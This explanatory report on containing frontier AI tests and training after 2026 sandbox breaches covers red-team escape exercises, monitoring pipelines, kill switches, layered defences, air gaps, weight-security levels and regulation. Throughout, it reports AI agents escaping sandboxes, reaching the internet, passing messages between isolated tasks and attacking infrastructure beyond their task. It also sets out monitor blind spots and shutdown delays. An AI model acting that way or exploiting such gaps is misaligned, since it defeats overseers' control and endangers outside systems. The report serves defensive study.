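The largest disclosed test of this kind followed OpenAI's September 20 incident. OpenAI had teams of its strongest models, including an upcoming version of Astra specialised for cyber work, attack the rebuilt training environment. The models tried to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks meant to be isolated. OpenAI published the results on October 23.

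OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens on the exercise. A token is a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so 200 billion tokens would be about 150 billion words, or three million test runs of 50,000 words each. The total probably includes text that the agents read as well as text they wrote.

The conditions favoured the attacking agents. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) notes that OpenAI explicitly told the agents to look for weaknesses and gave some of them source code and technical documentation. An agent working on an ordinary task would usually have no such instructions or materials.

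The agents found previously unknown flaws in more than one layer of the defences, and weaknesses in almost every remaining service with limited internet access. OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions and added monitoring. It also sent fixes to the maintainers of several open-source projects that other organisations use in their sandboxes. Those organisations benefit only once they install the new versions, and some sandbox products have taken more than a year to adopt them.

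The results support removing services wherever possible instead of trying to guard them all. They are less useful for estimating how often an agent would escape in normal use. The favourable conditions probably made success more likely, but a training run gives agents far more attempts.

Constantin reports OpenAI's statement that the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. This is encouraging, but it is OpenAI's judgement of its own defences, and it doesn't rule out a difficult way out. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that it does not yet know about. The test therefore has to be repeated with each stronger model, and the environment needs monitoring that would still work after an agent escaped through an unknown flaw.

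### Live monitoring

Monitors can watch an agent's network traffic, tool calls and written reasoning. Traffic records don't depend on anything the agent writes, but a permitted connection may look the same whatever its purpose. Tool calls show what the agent is trying to do, though a long command can be hard to interpret. Written reasoning may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but only if the agent writes it down. OpenAI therefore measures how easily monitors can detect a model's bad intentions, during training and before release.

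Anthropic asks outside testers to monitor all three continuously and to give the monitor a description of what the exercise permits. Without it, a monitor in a hacking test could hardly tell an authorised attack on a practice server from a forbidden attack on a real one, because both may involve the same commands.

For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier to flag aggressive probing of the environment, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A human reviewer could not respond in time to prevent the call. However, a false alarm wastes a test run. If the classifier ends the runs of aggressive models more often, it will also lower their scores, so testers should report how many runs it ended. Anthropic did not publish error rates when it announced the classifier.

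In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system with several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

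A hypothetical example shows why a developer would want several stages of detection. Suppose 14 of 141,006 runs involve a real breach. A detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will produce about 13 real alerts and 141 false ones, so fewer than one alert in ten is real. If a second stage dismisses 95 per cent of the false alerts and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones, staff receive about 12 real alerts and seven false ones, few enough to investigate properly.

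People who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found this problem in a related system that checks training environments for faults. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed its warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Even an accurate monitor misses bad behaviour in runs it doesn't cover. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A 10 per cent sample, for instance, would miss any single bad run nine times out of ten. OpenAI monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before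 that breach. This estimate is probably somewhat flattering, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising such behaviour.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. In August it required monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for all tool use by Astra. By November it was monitoring everything its frontier models produced in research, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

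### Stopping the run

An alert offers no protection until the run stops. Under the rule OpenAI announced in August, a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before this rule, on-call staff had advised that a test could continue after an alert.

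The rule still leaves the decision to people, although *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up the activity, and the pause could come up to 30 minutes after that, so the whole process could take about an hour.

An agent can do a great deal in an hour. The following figures assume, purely for illustration, that each agent runs one command every five seconds:

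| Time before the run stops | Commands by one agent | Commands by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 7 | 7,000 |
| 30 minutes | 360 | 360,000 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 720,000 |
| 2.5 hours | 1,800 | 1,800,000 |

The last row is close to what happened on September 20. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, but the run continued for hours. Most of the delay came after detection, so a better detector would have made little difference.

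OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models, described in its *Control Room*. The system connects to every research workload that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 日本時事新聞 explains that it works on the servers that run the model, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. The delay exists because those servers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the company now pages its security staff and stops the work automatically.

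Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This is safer, because otherwise an agent or an intruder could remove the control by crashing it. But an ordinary fault in Control Room can interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research, so the company has a strong reason to keep the system simple and reliable.

Stopping a model's output does not stop programs it has already started. A script running in a sandbox can keep sending data, and one on an outside server is beyond the tester's control. Responders also need to cut the environment's network connections, freeze its virtual machines and cancel any credentials the agent could have obtained. Testers should rehearse these steps with a harmless program, since an untested shutdown may fail when they need it, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September.

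Fast shutdown limits damage but doesn't prevent the first harmful action. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan in early September that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI moved to offline training the following month, which addresses part of this criticism.

### Investigating and restarting

Once the run has stopped, staff should copy the logs, the model's transcripts and the state of the frozen machines before anyone repairs or deletes anything. They should then work out which systems the agent reached and tell the owners of any outside ones. They should also search earlier runs for the same behaviour, because the boundary has often already failed in a run that nobody noticed.

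Breaches that did no damage are also worth investigating, because they may involve the same faults as serious ones, and fixing those faults early is much easier. By November, OpenAI's policy was to investigate any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm. Any employee can propose that the company disclose a case, and if staff disagree, an internal safety group decides.

Restarting a test needs its own rules. In July, OpenAI resumed testing after fixing the flaw it had found, and by July 8 agents had found another. After the September incident, Kahn reports, the company said it would keep training paused until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for others. It has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A sensible arrangement would let anyone on the team stop a test but require someone who doesn't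 depend on its results to approve a restart.

OpenAI wants to require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, gives early guidelines for these documents, which would also cover investigations of past incidents. The documents are modelled on safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this standard aspirational and acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models, whose behaviour can change unexpectedly as they become more capable.

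### A worked example of independent layers

Any of these checks can fail, so testers rely on several layers. Layers that share a weakness can fail together, and the chance of this happening at least once grows with the number of runs. The example below uses the number of runs from Anthropic's first review, 141,006, but its failure rates are invented.

If the first layer has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in each run, the expected number of failures over 141,006 runs is about 14, and at least one failure is almost certain.

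If a second layer fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the first, an agent gets out only when both fail, so the expected number of escapes falls to 14.1 × 0.01, or about 0.14. For rare, independent events with an expected number λ, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), which here is about 13 per cent.

Suppose that a tenth of the first layer's failures also disable the second layer, perhaps because both depend on the same administrator account. These shared failures produce 1.41 expected escapes. The other nine-tenths produce 14.1 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.13. The total is about 1.5, and the chance of at least one escape rises to about 78 per cent.

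| Arrangement | Expected escapes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 14 | Over 99.99% |
| Two independent layers | 0.14 | 13% |
| Two layers, with a tenth of first-layer failures disabling the second | 1.5 | 78% |
| The same, plus a third layer that those failures also disable | 1.4 | 76% |
| Two layers, with a hundredth of first-layer failures disabling the second | 0.28 | 24% |

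Over many runs, too, the independence of the layers matters more than their number. The last two rows compare two ways to improve the 78 per cent arrangement. Adding a third layer with the same weakness barely helps, even though that layer also works 99 per cent of the time when nothing disables it. Keeping two layers and removing most of their shared weakness cuts the chance of an escape by more than two-thirds.

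Real failures cluster more than the example assumes. A wrong setting usually affects every run that uses the same environment, so a tester may go months without a failure and then have a thousand in one batch. Checking the configuration before each batch is most useful against this kind of fault. The chance of failure also rises when agents can share what they learn, or when testers check the sandbox with one model and then run a stronger one in it.

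Monitoring is also a layer of defense, and it can share weaknesses with the barriers it covers. If the monitor runs on the same host as the sandbox, code that takes over the host may disable both. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent. After the September incident, it added blocks in two independent layers.

To check that the two layers work independently, testers switch off one layer, with no model connected, and repeat the forbidden connections from inside the sandbox. The other layer should still block every attempt, and the monitor should still report each one. Testers then restore the first layer and repeat the test with the second switched off. If switching off one layer silently disables the other, the environment has fewer independent layers than its diagram shows.

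## How much isolation high-risk AI testing needs

Checks and monitoring can expose flaws in a boundary but can't prove that none remain. To deal with the remaining risk, some security practitioners want to disconnect high-risk tests from every outside network, while OpenAI has kept a small number of heavily restricted connections. OpenAI's experiments suggest that changing how a model behaves can prevent many attacks, which might make the boundary less important.

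### The argument for a true air gap

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Alspach reported the views of several security practitioners. Harpreet Sidhu of Accenture said, "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Andrew Scott of Todyl, a cybersecurity vendor, said developers should "definitely" consider stronger isolation because they are responsible for protecting the public from their tests. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology said the industry needed a safe place to test such models, and pointed to the centre his company runs for customers.

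All three work for companies that sell security products or technology services, and Konrad was promoting a test centre. They also spoke almost four weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, when much less was known about how the barriers had failed.

Sidhu reasons that agents look for a flaw in one barrier and then move on to the next. Every network connection depends on software that may have such flaws, and thousands of attempts make an agent more likely to find one. OpenAI's October exercise is good evidence for this view. Its agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service with limited internet access, even though the company had been strengthening the environment since July.

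The July breach is weaker evidence, because removing the package service's own internet connection might have been enough to prevent it. An air gap would have removed that connection and any others the designers had overlooked, but people would still have carried data across the gap, and machines inside it would still have communicated with each other.

### The argument for keeping some connections

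According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's cluster still uses outside connections for performance measurements, logs and authentication. OpenAI says in its technical report that it is limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations and watching those connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes of data.

OpenAI could do most of these jobs without a two-way connection. It could run an authentication service inside the cluster and send logs and measurements out through a data diode. Stopping a run from outside is harder, because OpenAI's Control Room is a central system connected to every research workload. A cluster without that connection could receive a regular "continue" signal through a second, inward-facing diode and shut the model down if the signal stopped. Otherwise, people on site would have to stop it.

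A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, not counting holidays and illness. OpenAI's most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. Keeping one person from each team on site around the clock would take almost 13 employees per cluster. A large developer could afford this for one or two clusters, but a small institute probably could not.

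The reasons for allowing outside connections therefore have more to do with cost and speed than technical necessity. They are most convincing for monitoring, since a central team that sees every cluster may notice a pattern that local staff miss. In a disconnected cluster with poor monitoring, agents could exchange messages for weeks without anyone acting on it, as they did inside OpenAI's network. An outward diode would provide most of the benefit of central monitoring without giving outsiders a way in, although the cluster would no longer meet NIST's definition of air-gapped.

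### How much to rely on the model's behaviour

A well-behaved model would rarely test its boundary. Attacks on infrastructure outside the task fell more than a hundredfold in experiments with Codex's prompt and harness. In its August summary, OpenAI reports a similar fall with ChatGPT's prompt and harness. In both cases, the company says the rate "can" fall this far, so the figure may describe a good case rather than the average.

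OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports progress in the models' own behaviour. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoys that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to access the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the benchmark. Astra never tried to, and still solved some of the tasks properly. In a separate test, a reviewing system rejected one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection.

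This is a large improvement between two models, but OpenAI did not say how many decoy tests it ran. If Astra passed 100 out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The tests were also simulated, and a model may behave better if it recognises a decoy.

Even rare attacks add up over many thousands of runs, and a developer can't rely on good behaviour during the training that is supposed to teach it. OpenAI notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. The model behind most of the July breach was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

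Capability tests can still use part of this approach by telling the model which systems are off limits while leaving the classifiers off. This instruction doesn't have to weaken the model's attacks on permitted targets. But a prompt that discouraged hacking altogether would lower the score, and the test would no longer measure what someone with stolen weights could do.

A model's good behaviour and its isolation are most useful together, but they aren't fully independent layers of safety. A model that attacks mainly when it notices an opening will attack more often where the boundary is weak. In August, OpenAI required its strictest isolation for Astra, and after the decoy tests it still described alignment training as only one layer of safety. That seems right for any model that can find unknown flaws.

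### What isolation and pauses cost

The costs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 came mostly from interrupting work to strengthen environments already in use.

| Cost | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Paused training | Two weeks for reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; largest run on hold until August 28; another 11 days for its most advanced training after the September incident | Several weeks for higher-risk training environments; some still on hold at the end of August |
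| Paused tests | Research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, then a case-by-case restart | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own |
| Reassigned staff | Moved staff to security, safety and alignment; no number published | About 150 product engineers, plus some researchers |
| Extra computing | About 20 per cent of the computing used to run monitored models | No figure published |

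Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Experts told Fortune that investigating the breach had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. This outside estimate leaves out staff time, delays and the cost to Hugging Face.

The 20 per cent for monitoring applies only to the models that OpenAI monitors, not to all of a developer's computing. If running those models took a quarter of a developer's computing, monitoring would add 5 per cent to the total. OpenAI says the extra computing needed varies substantially between workloads.

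Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* mentions the 150 engineers alongside the response to the summer's incidents. Anthropic says the effort began in early April, when it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. Most had done so by early summer. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on the effort, the total would be about $19 million. Some of that work improved reliability and privacy, so only part of the cost was for isolation.

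A developer that built strong isolation from the start would avoid many of these interruptions, but would have to keep paying for separate equipment. Neither company has published this cost, which depends heavily on how often the equipment is in use. If tests keep a disconnected cluster busy 30 per cent of the time and no other work can use it, each useful hour costs 3.3 times as much as on a fully used cluster. At 90 per cent, it costs 1.1 times as much. An air gap therefore costs less per hour of testing for a developer that tests continuously than for one that tests a new model every few months.

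Good organisation can limit the harm from slow patching. If staff import updates once a week and spend three days checking each batch, an update waits about six and a half days on average. By comparison, one sandbox product took more than 471 days to adopt a new version of its underlying engine. If the sandbox itself has a serious flaw, staff can pause the tests until they install the fix.

### Access for outside testers

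Since an air gap rules out testing through the developer's API, an outside tester needs either a copy of the weights or access to the developer's facility, and both require some trust. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem" in which a model's owner and an outside evaluator each want to keep some of their information private. The owner may want to protect the weights and the details of its safeguards. The evaluator may want to protect its questions, because a developer that has seen them could train a model to pass. According to the paper, current and proposed methods rarely account for the evaluator's privacy.

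The location of an air-gapped test affects whether the developer or the evaluator takes the greater risk. If the evaluator runs the weights on its own disconnected cluster, the developer never sees the questions but has to trust the evaluator to guard the weights. If the test takes place at the developer's facility, the weights stay there, but the evaluator has to run its questions on the developer's machines.

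Testers may also need more than the weights. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI provided unreleased safeguard prototypes and model versions with certain guardrails removed, and did custom work to support the testing. Setting all this up in a sealed environment would take longer, and the developer's engineers could not fix faults remotely. If the extra work discouraged outside testing altogether, the loss of independent scrutiny could outweigh the benefit of better containment.

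### Matching isolation to the test

Tests differ in what a model could affect and in what access it needs, so they don't all need the same isolation.

| Type of test | What the model could affect | Access it needs | Isolation this argues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about hazardous knowledge, without tools | People who read its answers | A link to the program that asks the questions | A segment with tight limits on staff access, or a classified network if the questions are classified |
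| Cyber agents without safeguards | Any system they can reach | Practice targets and attack tools | No direct or indirect path to the internet, and an air gap for the most capable models |
| Long autonomous tasks | Files, accounts and services within reach over hours or days | Software, documents and sometimes websites | A closed environment with stored content, and limited live access only with production safeguards on |
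| Reinforcement-learning training | Any system within reach, and the model's own later behaviour | Scoring programs and fast links that deliver new weights | No outside path from the sandboxes, and very few outside connections for the cluster |

When a model only answers questions, the danger is in the text, because the model cannot attack a server. The most important controls are therefore on who can read the questions and answers and where staff store them. A second model that scores the answers receives the same dangerous text, so it has to be inside the boundary too.

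The case for an air gap is strongest for cyber agents, because their task is to attack computers. If an air gap cost $20 million a year more than strong segmentation and reduced the annual chance of a serious breakout from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, it would be worth paying for as long as the average breakout did more than $500 million of damage ($20 million divided by 0.04). If segmentation alone reduced the chance to 2 per cent, the threshold would be $2 billion.

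These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But they show why people who agree about how an air gap works can still disagree about whether to use one. They also suggest that the choice should depend on the model as well as the type of test, since a more capable model is more likely to break out and could do more damage if it did.

In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra could find new flaws in many hardened systems and turn them into working attacks largely on its own, if it had suitable tools and access. An air gap seems justified for testing such a model without safeguards, at least when the developer can run the test itself. For weaker models, a closed environment with independent layers of control is probably enough.

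Long autonomous tasks need stricter isolation than their subject may suggest. Even an agent with a harmless task, such as writing a market report, may start to probe its surroundings if it is stuck for many hours. Testers should give it practice accounts instead of real ones. An offline version of the task will measure some abilities less accurately, but this is usually acceptable.

Training involves the most attempts and can reward a model for escaping its sandbox, so training sandboxes need rules at least as strict as those for cyber tests. Disconnecting the whole training cluster is possible, but the developer would have to put all the weights, data and staff tools inside. OpenAI instead keeps the agents offline and allows the cluster a few outside connections. This is a reasonable compromise if no sandbox can reach the machines that use those connections.

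OpenAI also varies its protections by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* emphasises sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Relying most on isolation during research makes sense because a model has had the least safety training at that stage.

### RAND's security levels for model weights

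Protecting weights from theft requires a different way of deciding how much isolation is enough. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, each by the strongest kind of attack that a system could probably withstand.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
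| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

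The levels are defined by results, so installing a particular kind of network is not enough to reach one. In the nearer term, the report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hardening the interfaces through which programs use the weights. To defend against the most capable states, it recommends physical limits on bandwidth and completely isolated networks for training and research. Nevo and colleagues thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level.

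A commercial model can't run on a completely isolated network, because customers have to reach it. The report suggests developing special hardware that holds the model's weights and lets users run the model without being able to copy them. A developer that keeps its research copies behind an air gap would therefore still need another way to protect the copies in its products.

The levels concern theft and barely cover how to contain an agent. A model with public weights needs no protection from thieves but may need a very strong sandbox. The estimates of people and money also date from 2024 and assume human attackers. In its technical report, OpenAI warns organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction. If agents can do much of the work, a smaller group may now be able to carry out an attack that once took ten specialists several months, and a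 system that met the third level in 2024 may no longer meet it.

### Testing on classified networks

Governments already test some models on classified networks, mainly because the test questions are secret. In 2024, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, to test Claude in a top-secret environment. The agency's specialists examined whether Claude could reveal information that would help someone make a nuclear weapon. Anthropic believed no one had used a frontier model in such an environment before.

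Because the agency could not share its classified questions and findings with Anthropic, it gave the company's engineers a list of warning signs they were allowed to use. They used the list to develop a classifier that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as questions about power stations or medicine. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. The list was useful to export because it was short enough to review and let engineers improve the model's safeguards without seeing the secret material behind it.

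In October 2024, a US national security memorandum directed the Energy Department to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and the NSA to develop classified tests for cyber threats. Developers have also put models on classified systems for purposes other than testing. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide a model for Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists use it for research.

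Classified networks suit question-answering tests well, because the model needs no internet access and the specialists already have access. An autonomous cyber agent is harder to test there, because the network is protected against outsiders and the agent would start inside, near the secrets. It would need its own segment or, preferably, a separate cluster with no connection to the rest of the classified network.

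Secrecy also makes the results harder to assess. Outsiders cannot examine the questions, the scores or the network, so they have to trust the agency and the developer. Such secrecy may be unavoidable when tests cover nuclear weapons, but it would be hard to justify for tests that don't involve secret information.

### What laws and codes require

A law can require a developer to publish its safety practices, report incidents or isolate its tests. A developer could meet the first two requirements without strengthening a weak sandbox, as long as it described the sandbox honestly and reported every escape on time. Current rules in the EU and three American states mostly require publication and reporting, and none of them requires an air gap.

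| Rule | Publishing and reporting | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Give the EU's AI Office safety documents and report serious incidents | Protect weights from theft; sandboxes are one suggested measure |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | No particular design; the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights |
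| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No particular design |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No particular design |

The EU code comes closest to requiring isolation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and following the code is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under the code, signatories should protect unreleased weights against insiders and non-state attackers, though they may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The code also mentions sandboxes as a way to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to an outside system. Signatories have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity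 breach involving a model.

SB 53 could still affect isolation indirectly. Large developers have to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer whose framework promised offline cyber tests could therefore break the law by running them online. But the law also gives developers a reason to write vague promises.

New York law defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first in any state law. An independent auditor could discover that a developer's sandboxes don't match its published framework.

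California doesn't require developers to report every escape from a sandbox. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The breach of Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it might qualify only under the deception provision.

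Reporting deadlines also vary. Anthropic had identified three incidents by July 24 and disclosed them publicly on July 30. A developer that waited six days to report a qualifying incident to the authorities would meet California's deadline but miss New York's.

The state laws are aimed at developers and don't place the same duties directly on testers. This is another gap, because several of the 2026 incidents took place in environments run by a contractor or by UK AISI. A developer can impose isolation rules through its agreements with testers, as Anthropic now does.

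OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* may also leave out some internal tests. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. The framework applies the company's risk assessment and mitigation processes to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The treatment of internal models is important because an unreleased research model drove most of the July breach.

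OpenAI's voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is broader on this point. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. After deciding that Astra might be such a model, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted network access, and paused Astra work that did not meet the new standard. The policy affected how OpenAI handled Astra, but the company can change the policy.

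OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to require developers, and the companies that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control. A general duty like this would let security methods change as models improve. Regulators could make the duty easier to enforce by adding a few testable requirements, such as a check for indirect paths before every high-risk cyber test.

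### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

This claim concerns the quality of the safeguards, not late or missing paperwork. If it succeeds, developers could be liable for poor isolation even where no law specifies how to isolate a test. That would give them a financial reason to strengthen isolation before an incident and to keep records of their checks.

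Foreseeability is likely to be a central question. An internal OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, and after an alert in June, staff advised that a test could continue. Both facts support the state's claim. Against the claim, OpenAI had tested the sandbox, blocked direct internet access and fixed the first flaw it found. The agents then used a flaw that nobody had known about. A court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have removed the package service's internet connection before resuming the tests on July 7.
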